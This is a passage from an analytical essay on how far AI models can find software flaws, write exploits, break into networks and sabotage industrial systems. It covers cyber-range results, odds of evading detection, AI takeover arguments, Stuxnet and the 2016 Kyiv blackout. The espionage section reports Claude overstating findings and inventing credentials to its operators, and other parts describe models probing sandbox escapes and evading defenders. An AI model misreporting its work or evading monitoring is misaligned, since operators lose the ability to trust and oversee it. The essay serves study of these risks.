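The theorem is less restrictive in practice than it sounds. It rules out a single method that works on every program, but people have proved particular programs free of whole classes of error. It also assumes a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer has a limited number of possible states, so in principle an analyst could check them all. But even one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, which is too many for anyone to check one by one. Whether a real program can crash is therefore a computation-limited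 question.

Another way around the theorem is to accept that some safe code will be rejected. The Rust compiler does this by rejecting any ordinary code that it cannot show to be memory-safe. But programs that deal directly with hardware need exceptions to this rule. Mythos Preview found a memory flaw in one such exception, in software that cloud companies use to isolate customers' systems from one another.

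Attackers have an easier task than defenders in one respect. They can prove that a flaw exists with a single input that crashes the program, which anyone can quickly check, but defenders can't prove that no flaws remain by running the program many times without a crash.

### Whether brute force would be enough

Testers have long looked for flaws by feeding a program roughly random inputs until something crashes, a method called fuzzing. Carlini and colleagues write that people once feared fuzzing would mainly help attackers, but that it is now an essential tool for defenders. Because trials are so easy to run, intelligence might seem unnecessary, since a cleverer machine would only find the same flaws a little sooner.

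The argument confuses the cost of a trial with its chance of success. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, gives a formula that keeps them apart. Let r be the share of available guesses that would work. A searcher with skill β picks a good guess with probability β and otherwise guesses at random. The chance that a trial succeeds is then

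β + (1 − β) · r.

The table compares a skilled searcher (β = 0.9) with a less skilled one (β = 0.1) and a purely random one (β = 0).

| Share of guesses that work | Advantage over the less skilled searcher | Advantage over the random searcher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.7 times | 1.9 times |
| 1 in 100 | 8.3 times | 90 times |
| 1 in a billion | 9 times | 900 million times |

Skill hardly matters when half of all guesses work. As good guesses become rarer, the skilled searcher's lead over the less skilled one approaches a factor of nine, the ratio of their skills. Luuk proves that this lead cannot exceed that ratio, but the lead over a random searcher has no such limit. The time each test takes doesn't affect these leads, but it does affect how long the search takes. In Luuk's simulations, even a flawless searcher needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, compared with 9.4 when they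 were a hundred times faster.

Luuk uses the formula to argue against a sudden AI takeover through new physical inventions. He argues that where good guesses are rare enough for intelligence to help a lot, each test also takes a long time. He accepts that digital problems can be an exception, because good guesses can be rare while tests are fast. His model is deliberately simple and assumes that a skilled searcher can somehow recognise the best guess before testing it, so the formula cannot be used to work out how rare good guesses are in real software.

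FFmpeg is among the most thoroughly tested programs in the world, and researchers have written papers on how to fuzz software of this kind. Even so, Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old vulnerability in it. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, automated tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the flaw.

FFmpeg divides each video frame into numbered slices, and it used one very high number to mean "no slice here". That number clashes with a real slice number only in a frame with more than 65,000 slices. Real frames have a handful, and random changes to ordinary videos are extremely unlikely to produce one that large, so running the line was not enough to expose the flaw. For comparison, if a line of code fails for one value out of 2³² (about 4.3 billion), five million random tries have roughly a 0.1% chance of hitting it. A reader who notices that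 one number has two meanings can work out which input will fail and test it straight away.

The FFmpeg flaw was not especially dangerous, and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to exploit, but it is evidence that years of random trials can miss something that a careful reader finds. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* provides more evidence. It lists flaws that were 15 and 20 years old, and one, in the layout of very long tables, that fuzzers had missed for years.

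Finding flaws still depends partly on brute force. Anthropic ran about a thousand searches on OpenBSD because most of them would not find the worst flaw. The model was skilled enough that a thousand attempts were sufficient, and a weaker model might find some of the same flaws with more attempts.

### Flaws that do not crash anything

All of these results depend on the crash detector, but many flaws do not involve memory. A login page that lets in a stranger who skips one step does so without crashing. Carlini and colleagues call these flaws logic bugs, which are gaps between what the code does and what it was supposed to do. Mythos Preview found many of them, including ways to become an administrator without a password, but the researchers could not confirm them almost automatically, as they had with memory flaws.

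Some of the missing information is about people's intentions. The code shows that a visitor can open a certain file, but only the developers may know whether they meant to allow it. A model can often guess the intention, for example that a login page should keep strangers out. Criminals appear to have already used a model's guesses in this way. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first exploit for an unknown flaw that it believes attackers developed with AI, which a criminal group planned to use on a large scale. According to HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors*, the group used a language model to find a logic bug that let it bypass two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool.

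Judging how serious a flaw is also takes knowledge from outside the code, such as how people install the program and which parts strangers can reach. The evidence on how well models do this is mixed. Experts hired by Carlini and colleagues checked 198 reports and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases. But *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), which compared ratings about five months into the project, found that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while the software's maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that AI is great at finding bugs but "still weak at understanding security context".

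A company that sells a program without its source code still gives the buyer every instruction that the computer will carry out. Mythos Preview can rebuild plausible source code from those instructions, then search both the rebuilt code and the original program for flaws. Anthropic used this method offline to find flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems, including some that gave full control of smartphones. If an attacker can copy a program, keeping its source secret mainly adds to the computation needed to find flaws. Finding flaws is harder in software that runs only on its owner's servers, because an attacker has no copy to study.

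### A clear gain in exploits, an unclear one in discovery

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. It combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure exploit writing, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months.

Epoch AI could not tell how much of the improvement in finding vulnerabilities came from Mythos Preview itself. Twenty-one large organizations published serious vulnerabilities at a rate 142% above their 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had also given them a lot of free computing, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The security company AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised, though recognising a flaw may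 be easier than finding it among thousands of files. In curl, which other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities, but only one was real, and its severity was low. The security expert Bruce Schneier flatly denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier on Security).

One of Anthropic's tests comes closer to a fair comparison. Each model made one run on each of roughly 7,000 starting points in open-source programs. Opus 4.6 produced about 250 to 275 crashes of the two mildest kinds, while the newer Mythos Preview produced 595, more than twice as many. The runs may not have cost the same, and the test rewards exploitation as well as discovery. Still, the result makes Schneier's denial hard to accept in full, and it suggests a much smaller gain in discovery than the jump from 2 Firefox exploits to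 181.

Another possible explanation for the curl result is that well-maintained software is running short of flaws that this kind of search can find. Good design can also block an attack even where flaws remain. Mythos Preview found vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger remotely, but over several thousand scans the kernel's layers of defence kept it from producing a working exploit for them. The exploits it did write required an ordinary user account on the machine. Mozilla had changed Firefox's design after researchers found ways out of its sandbox, and its logs showed the model repeatedly trying similar routes without success. Carlini and colleagues expect hard barriers to keep their value, but they expect defences that only make an attack tedious to lose much of theirs, because a model will do tedious work quickly.

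Later models have widened the lead in exploits. Epoch AI judged Claude Mythos 5, which came out in June, modestly better than the preview. Anthropic reported that the later Claude Opus 5 improved at finding flaws but stayed far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Mythos 5.1 matched or beat Mythos 5 across Anthropic's internal security tests and was well ahead of Opus 5 on almost all of them. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, is better still at finding vulnerabilities.

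Seven months after holding back Mythos Preview, Anthropic put a stronger model on general sale. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two names refer to the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology that block most of what had worried the company, while organizations must apply for Mythos.

### Repair at human speed

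When Carlini and colleagues published their results in April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, *Project Glasswing* (2026), concluded that software security is now limited by how fast people can verify, report and patch flaws, rather than by how fast they can find them. By that date, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported.

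Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for its work on open-source software. On 2 November they stood as follows:

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

About 12% of the reported flaws had a patch, and the outside firms had not yet reviewed most of the candidates. More than half of the reports had gone to maintainers without outside review, so some may be false alarms. The totals are also somewhat rough. Garrity found that Anthropic's summary page listed 421 patched flaws while its detailed list showed only 202. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company later lowered some totals after finding that many reported flaws were duplicates.

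Repair is slower than discovery partly because it is harder to check. Ben Asher and colleagues note that a patch has to remove the flaw without breaking anything else. A program can confirm that the old input no longer causes a crash, but it is less certain that everything else still works, because tests cover only part of what users rely on and the maintainers cannot see most of the machines that will run the new version. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, point to outages at several large organizations in November as a sign that hurried patches were breaking things. They also report that more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been made public in 2026 by 13 November, more than twice the total for 2025.

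But much of the delay comes from a shortage of people. Stenberg finds that each report to curl takes hours or days to assess, while fixing a confirmed flaw is usually quick. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Organizations with more staff did better. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, but more than 100 people contributed code to the effort. Businesses that used an Anthropic tool to scan their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The maker of Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, has moved to a two-week update cycle, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026).

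AI systems can take over some of this work, such as removing duplicate reports and drafting patches. But a patch protects a machine only once its owner installs it, and until then attackers can use the patch to find the flaw. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 publicly known flaws in the Linux kernel, and the model picked out 40 that looked exploitable. It then wrote working exploits for more than half of those without help. Each exploit used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks.

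## Breaking into a working network

Breaking into the network of a company or ministry is the strongest counterexample within computing to the claim that missing information limits software problems less than physical engineering. The programs on such a network may be public, but an outsider doesn't know which machines it contains, how they connect, who has access to what, which settings the administrators chose, or who is watching. An attacker can't work out these facts by studying published code. An attacker who has copied a program can fail a thousand times on a private machine without anyone knowing, but every attempt to learn about the network takes place on somebody else's machine, and the owner may notice.

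The four questions therefore have worse answers for a working network. The attacker cannot see the whole system. A trial costs almost no money, but it can end the whole operation. An attacker can buy the same products as the target and practise on them, but cannot reproduce the target's passwords, staff habits or a setting that somebody changed years ago. The attacker can automatically check some results, such as whether a stolen password opens an account, but not whether the defenders have noticed, because a defender who spots an intruder may keep quiet and watch.

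In an exercise on a real network, a team from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, attacked another federal organization (CISA, 2024). The team took over one part of the network completely but could not move into the part that ran Windows, because it lacked the credentials (passwords and similar proofs of identity). In a parallel effort, it got into the Windows part by phishing (tricking staff with fake messages) and found administrator credentials there that somebody had left unprotected. Those credentials gave the team access to everything else. The defenders noticed nothing during the first phase. Missing credentials blocked one route for these skilled attackers, but they were still able to get in by another.

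### The odds of going unnoticed

Suppose that each probe of a live network has a probability p of alerting the defenders, whatever happened on earlier probes. The chance that n probes all go unnoticed is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If each probe has a 1% chance (p) of being noticed, the chance that every probe goes unnoticed is about 50% for 69 probes, 37% for 100, and less than 1% for 500.

| Probes needed | Chance that each raises an alarm | Chance of no alarm at all |
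|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 61% |
| 100 | 1% | 37% |
| 500 | 1% | 0.7% |
| 500 | 0.1% | 61% |

Skill can help an intruder choose better questions, which reduces the number of probes (n), and disguise each probe better, which reduces the chance (p) that it raises an alarm. A tenfold reduction in either has almost the same effect, because for small p the chance of raising no alarm is close to e^(−pn), which depends only on the product pn.

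The formula is a simplification. An intruder who finds a blind spot in the monitoring can repeat the same undetected action hundreds of times. But an analyst may connect many small oddities, none of which would have raised an alarm alone.

Defenders can also plant decoys, which are machines, files or accounts with no legitimate use, so anybody who touches one is probably an intruder. If 2 out of 20 machines are decoys and the intruder can't tell which, the chance of trying five machines without touching a decoy is 55%, and the chance for ten machines is 24%. A clever intruder may spot a decoy from an inconsistency, such as an account that nobody ever uses, but only if the intruder has enough access to see it. Decoys can also hold false information, so even a patient intruder may end up with a mistaken understanding of the network.

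The formula leaves out the attacker's speed. Sending 500 probes in an hour instead of a month may make them easier to notice, but it can also let the attacker finish before anyone acts on an alarm. Suppose an attack needs 500 probes and the defenders remove the intruder 24 hours after the first alarm. An attacker who makes a probe every two minutes finishes in under 17 hours, so even an alarm on the first probe comes too late. At one probe every 15 minutes, the attack takes just over five days, and the chance of finishing before removal is about 2%. If the defenders need only an hour, the faster attacker's chance falls below 1%. An attacker can therefore make up for poor stealth with speed, but only against defenders who respond slowly.

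### Maschmeyer's trilemma

Long before AI agents could attack networks, some scholars doubted that cyber operations were as powerful as people feared. Lennart Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma*, compared them in 2021 with the work of undercover spies. A spy infiltrates an organization and turns it against its owner, and a hacker does the same with a computer system. Both methods are cheaper and less risky than open force. But the attacker has to find weaknesses in a system that somebody else designed, and then stay hidden while using them. Maschmeyer argues that this effort limits an operation in three respects:

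- speed, the time from the start of the operation until it has an effect;
- intensity, which covers both how badly each target suffers and how many targets there are;
- control, over the target system and over the effects produced through it.

An attacker who gains speed, control or the ability to do damage tends to lose some of the other two. Attackers who hurry have less time to learn how the target works, so they do less damage or the wrong kind. A program that spreads by itself can reach a great many machines, but its makers lose much of their control over which ones. NotPetya, a destructive program that attackers released in Ukraine in 2017, went on to cripple companies around the world.

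Maschmeyer tested the theory on the conflict between Russia and Ukraine, which included five major disruptive cyber operations. Russia, a leading cyber power, had years to work against a much weaker opponent, so if any attacker could avoid the trade-offs, Russia should have been able to. Maschmeyer found that Russia still faced them.

Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, objected that the low estimate of how useful cyber operations are left out several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, replied that anyone who relies on secret exploitation faces the trilemma, and that cyber operations tend to become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and urgent.

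Much of the trilemma comes from missing information. Intruders are slow partly because they have to learn an unfamiliar system without being caught, and they lose control when they act before they have learned enough. An AI system that learns faster could do better on speed, intensity and control together, though it might still have to trade one against another. Maschmeyer's evidence comes from human operators, so it can't show how large that improvement would be.

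### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

Researchers measure how well AI systems attack networks by testing them on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice and testing. The best-known series comes from the UK's AISI. Its range The Last Ones simulates a small company's network, and a full attack takes 32 steps, from looking around to taking over every part of it. The range has four subnets (separate sections) and about 20 machines, and an expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. The designers planted a route through the network, and the model starts with network access.

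AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range. It did so in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Small chances of failure compound over a long chain of steps. An agent with a 95% chance of success at each of 32 steps, and no retries, would complete them all 19% of the time. With a 99% chance at each step, it would do so 72% of the time.

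AISI's agents could try again after failing, and nothing happened to them if they set off an alert. This makes it harder to tell how far computation limited them. They got further the more tokens they used, up to the limit of 100 million, but they used tokens to act as well as to reason, so more tokens also let them probe the network more. On a network where each probe had a 1% chance of setting off an alarm, those extra probes could be the riskiest part of the attack.

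Cooling Tower simulates a network that includes industrial control systems. Mythos Preview at first failed to complete it, though it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, not the industrial ones. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

The same publication estimates that, as of February 2026, the length of self-contained hacking tasks that models could reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded that trend. AISI cautions that these results don't show how the skills will carry over to defended real-world networks.

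Other groups have built ranges in larger numbers. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes a system that automatically assembles them from small environments with one vulnerability each. Its test set has 1,148 ranges based on 287 attack chains, and the ranges vary in number of steps, network size and how much the agent knows at the start. Leading models were much better at getting an early foothold than at continuing the attack from machine to machine.

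*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports that attacking agents succeeded 41% to 100% of the time, depending on the scenario. It concludes that fixed ranges, however complex, offer less and less resistance to the best AI agents, and it proposes adding AI defenders. Improvements in AI would then help both sides.

### Zero Energy

AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, comes closer to a real target. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI took five months to design, build and secure it, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Zero Energy is better secured than The Last Ones, and nobody planted a route through it. AISI told the models to gain administrative control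 of the Windows systems in the research part of the network, but gave them no hint of how to do it.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models succeeded in every run they completed.

| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
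| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, first version | none |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI's five months, which some press coverage compared with those five hours, were spent building a network rather than breaking into one. The model succeeded in all 12 runs, but this doesn't prove that it never fails, because a model with a 78% success rate would have about a 5% chance of doing the same.

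The models started without the facts they needed and worked out which questions would reveal them. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, quotes AISI's technical report, which describes the models forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them, combining what they learned from different systems, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges.

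The test had several conditions that made success easier than it would be against a real company with the same defences:

- AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, so the results do not apply to the versions that the public uses.
- Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI system responded to an attack.
- A mistake in the network's setup gave the models more internal access than AISI had intended. They had no credentials, but they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines that face outwards.
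- AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the most recent security updates.

The setup mistake in effect gave the models a foothold inside the network from the start, so the result is much better evidence about moving around inside a network than about getting in. Thesis9 reports that AISI's next version will test the two separately, with one starting point outside the network and one inside.

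Some features of the range may have made the attack harder. The models had no internet access, and the network was small and tidy, with no cloud services, forgotten old machines or real users. That left less to explore but also fewer mistakes to exploit, whereas CISA's testers had relied on staff falling for phishing and on administrator credentials left unprotected. AISI regards the results as a minimum because a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide might improve them.

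Zero Energy therefore weakens the part of the objection about hidden information much more than the part about detection. The layout, settings and route were all hidden, and the models found what they needed in hours. But being noticed had no consequences for them, so the test doesn't show whether they would have lasted that long on a network with an alert security team.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

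A real campaign provides some evidence that simulations cannot. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude, through Anthropic's coding tool, to try to break into about 30 organizations worldwide, and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. The estimate is based on the company's own records, and some security specialists were sceptical of it, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*.

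Claude also often overstated its findings to its operators and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results themselves, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

These errors show what happens where automatic checks are weak or risky to use. When an agent looks for memory flaws in a copy of a program, a crash detector exposes a false claim immediately, without alerting defenders. But the only sure way to check a stolen password is to use it on the live system, where defenders watch for failed logins. It is even harder to check whether a document is secret or valuable, because that depends on what the rest of the world already knows. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so Claude's record in that campaign is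 a poor guide to how often current models make such mistakes, but these claims are still hard to check.

Anthropic also identified and disrupted the campaign by monitoring its own service, so using its model exposed the attackers to the company as well as to their targets. Attackers can avoid the developer's monitoring by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own computers. The best open-weight models are weaker but improving. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI scheduled for open release in July 2026, completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not block the attempts.

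### Gathering hidden facts at machine speed

Defenders of the claim about software can accept that missing information limits an attack on a live network and still argue that the problem differs from a laboratory one. The facts an intruder lacks are mostly stored in computers. A program can retrieve them from anywhere in the world in a fraction of a second and can query many machines at once, whereas a test that requires ten years of exposure to seawater cannot be sped up. On this view, missing information does limit what an intelligent attacker can do, but only slightly, because the information arrives almost as fast as the attacker can use it.

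The ranges support this as far as collecting the information goes, and so do recent attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen a clear increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. Two months before that report, the expected increase had not appeared. The attacks exploited only familiar weaknesses, and the AI agents used tools that a typical attacker could already obtain. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) quotes the agency's explanation that what has changed is how quickly, persistently and cheaply attackers can operate.

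Persistence matters most to attackers who do not care which network they get into. If an agent has a 1% chance of getting into each organization, it has a 95% chance of getting into at least one of 300. A failed attempt at one rarely warns the rest in time. This helps criminals who will take money from anyone much more than it helps a spy who needs the files of one ministry.

It is much less clear whether AI is getting better at going unnoticed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compared that model with GPT-5.6 Sol. From Sol to Astra, average success rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only from 51% to 52% in evasion. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

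This may be because stealth depends on facts about the defenders that an intruder cannot easily obtain. It may also be because developers find stealth hard to train when the model gets no feedback on whether it has been detected. One pair of models isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. The lack of feedback would be easier to fix, since the builders of a cyber range can record every alarm and use the record as a score. If that is the obstacle, evasion could improve quickly once developers, or attackers with their own models, made the effort.

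Zorz (2026) reports in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* that attackers who use AI agents to run their attacks seem, for now, to be trading stealth for speed. This is broadly consistent with Maschmeyer's theory. The trade is reasonable for stealing data in one night, but poor for an intruder who needs to keep control of a system for months.

Many networks can still be broken into without much stealth or skill. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security tests over the summer of 2026. Most used basic methods, such as reusing exposed credentials, so the information they needed was barely hidden.

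How much an attacker gains from speed therefore depends on how fast defenders can respond, and defenders have trouble using AI to respond faster. Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, points out that attackers get a clear signal when an exploit works, while defenders often have no clear sign of success. Defenders also have to act on the live system. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, but a defender who blocks the wrong connection can shut down the business they are trying to protect. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it. The NCSC is developing a system of AI agents called Cyber Shield to find and fix weaknesses in government networks, but Chismon says nobody has yet worked out how to make autonomous defensive actions safe enough to use.

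## Sabotaging industrial machinery through its computers

An intruder who controls a network can copy, change or erase its data, but damaging a machine attached to the network takes a further step. Factories and power stations use industrial controllers, small computers that open valves, set the speed of motors and switch circuits on and off. An attacker who takes one over can send commands as easily as its owner can, but whether those commands do damage depends on how the metal, gas and electricity behave and what the people on duty do. AI models have completed Cooling Tower, the cyber range with industrial control systems, but it is a simulation, so they did not have to damage a real machine.

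Investigators have studied two real attacks closely enough to distinguish the attackers' work on code from their work on machinery. One probably damaged a uranium plant in Iran, and the other blacked out part of Kyiv.

### What Stuxnet's makers had to know

Stuxnet was a program that interfered with the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, in Iran, from about 2007 to 2010. Press reports attribute it to the United States and Israel. The plant used centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin very fast to separate the useful part of a uranium gas from the rest. Their design dated from around 1970, and Iran never got them to run reliably, so it kept the plant working by making new centrifuges faster than old ones broke.

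The control-system specialist Ralph Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, divides such an attack into three layers: the ordinary computers the program spreads through, the controllers it manipulates, and the equipment it damages. The controllers at Natanz were standard Siemens products, which an attacker could study at leisure. To damage the equipment, Stuxnet's makers had to know how Iran had grouped its centrifuges, how the plant coped when one failed, and how much strain the spinning parts could take. Langner argues that nobody could have learned enough from the plant's network traffic and computer settings, and suggests that whoever supplied the details knew the plant intimately.

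*Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency inspected the plant regularly but did not know which devices set the speed of its motors. Stuxnet attacked only certain types of these devices, so if Natanz was the target, Stuxnet's makers knew something that the inspectors did not. Such knowledge could also go out of date. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges in each group, which, according to Langner, would have made the first version of the attack useless.

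The makers also seem to have needed physical trials. Langner infers from the program's complexity that they must have tested it on a working group of centrifuges filled with real uranium gas, because empty ones respond quite differently. The New York Times had already reported such trials in January 2011. According to the Mail & Guardian's summary of that story, *Israel tested worm linked to Iran's atomic woes* (2011), unnamed intelligence and military experts said Israel had spun centrifuges virtually identical to Iran's at its Dimona nuclear complex and had tested the program there over the previous two years. The evidence is one inference and one anonymously sourced report, and Langner wrote after the report appeared, so his inference may not be independent of it. The reported dates also fit the later version of Stuxnet better than the first.

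That first version was apparently active by late 2007, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013). A simpler version, aimed at different equipment, followed in 2009, and a security company discovered it in 2010. The campaign therefore lasted about three years, not counting the unknown time its makers spent gathering intelligence and building the program. Langner thinks the makers wanted the centrifuges to wear out early so that Iranian engineers would blame their own machines, and he estimates that hiding the attack took well over half of the development cost.

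### A thousand centrifuges, perhaps

Albright and colleagues found that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, out of a peak of 8,692. Up to 10% of the machines normally broke each year. At that rate, a plant of this size would lose about 220 in three months, so ordinary wear does not easily explain the loss of 1,000 in a similar period. Albright and colleagues call Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but do not rule out others, such as a badly made batch. Iran's output of enriched uranium rose over the same months, though it remained far below what the centrifuges were designed to produce.

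Langner estimates that Stuxnet delayed the Iranian programme by two years, but acknowledges that its actual effect is unclear. He argues that destroying every running centrifuge at once would not have caused a longer delay. In the summer of 2010, Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in stock.

The attackers may not have known much more about the results than outside analysts did. Infected computers sent them some data until August 2010, when Iran blocked the connection. But they planned for the sabotage to look like ordinary centrifuge failures, which must have made it harder for them to count their successes.

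### An hour without power in Kyiv

On 17 December 2016, hackers linked to Russia opened the circuit breakers at a transmission station north of Kyiv and cut power to part of the city. Joe Slowik of the industrial security company Dragos examined logs from the network and found that the intrusion had taken months and had relied mostly on methods that a junior security tester would recognise (*Anatomy of an attack*, 2018). Only the final programs, which sent commands to the station's equipment, needed specialised knowledge.

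The results were modest. SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage* reports that power came back after just over an hour, whereas an attack on the Ukrainian grid a year earlier had caused outages of up to six hours. Dragos' first report on the malware, *CRASHOVERRIDE* (2017), treated the attack as more of a proof of concept than a full demonstration. Dragos expected such malware to cause outages of hours or perhaps a few days, but not weeks.

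In 2019 Slowik proposed that the blackout was only the first stage of a more destructive attack. According to *New clues show how Russia's grid hackers aimed for physical destruction* (Greenberg, 2019), the attackers cut the power and then tried to disable protective relays, the devices that disconnect equipment when the current becomes dangerous. If staff had then hurried to restore the power without that protection, a surge could have wrecked heavy equipment and caused outages lasting weeks or months. The order of the attackers' actions supports this reading, but nobody outside the group knows what they intended.

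The attempt on the relays failed because the program sent its messages to the wrong addresses. Slowik's 2018 paper attributes this to a basic programming error that left the component "effectively useless". If that is right, the attackers could have found the mistake without a copy of the station. A test with a single relay, or any computer set up to receive the messages, would have shown that nothing arrived. Greenberg's account is less definite and suggests a mistake in the network configuration. If the mistake depended on how the station's network was arranged, the attackers would have needed a copy with the same arrangement to find it.

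Correcting the error might not have been enough to cause damage. Greenberg reports that staff may have restored the power before the attack on the relays began, and that backup relays might have prevented a disaster anyway. Suppose the attackers thought there was a 50% chance that the station had working backups, and that such backups would defeat any plan they tried. Without learning more about the station, they would then have had at most a 50% chance of causing damage, however good their code was.

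Experiments can settle some of these physical questions, but they are expensive. In 2007 the Idaho National Laboratory destroyed a 27-ton diesel generator with digital commands to show that it was possible. An equivalent test for Kyiv would have needed high-voltage equipment carrying a realistic load and staff who reacted as the real operators would.

### The four questions for code and for machinery

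On the public evidence, the answers for the two attacks are roughly as follows.

| Part of the attack | Could the attackers see it in full? | Cost of a trial | Automatic check? | Would results on a copy carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet: code | Mostly, since the controllers were standard, but the plant's settings were secret | Low | Yes, the controller responds or it doesn't | Yes, if the settings match |
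| Stuxnet: centrifuges | Only through intelligence work | High, with working centrifuges and uranium gas | Yes for a break, but gradual wear takes time to show | Partly, since Iran's machines were unreliable and their layout changed |
| Kyiv: code | Mostly, since the equipment was commercial | Low | Yes, the message arrives or it doesn't | Yes, if the network is arranged the same way |
| Kyiv: station | Partly, with backups and staff reactions uncertain | Very high, since a successful trial wrecks equipment | Yes, damage is obvious | Uncertain, since it depends on the load and the staff |

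The answers for code are close to those for published software, and the answers for machinery are close to those for an engine under test. An attack meant to cause damage needs both parts to work, so an AI system that wrote the code in an afternoon could still have to wait for results from a test stand, though it might need fewer tests if it chose them well. The known failure at Kyiv, however, was in the code, the part that more skill or care could most easily have fixed.

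### When documents can replace hardware

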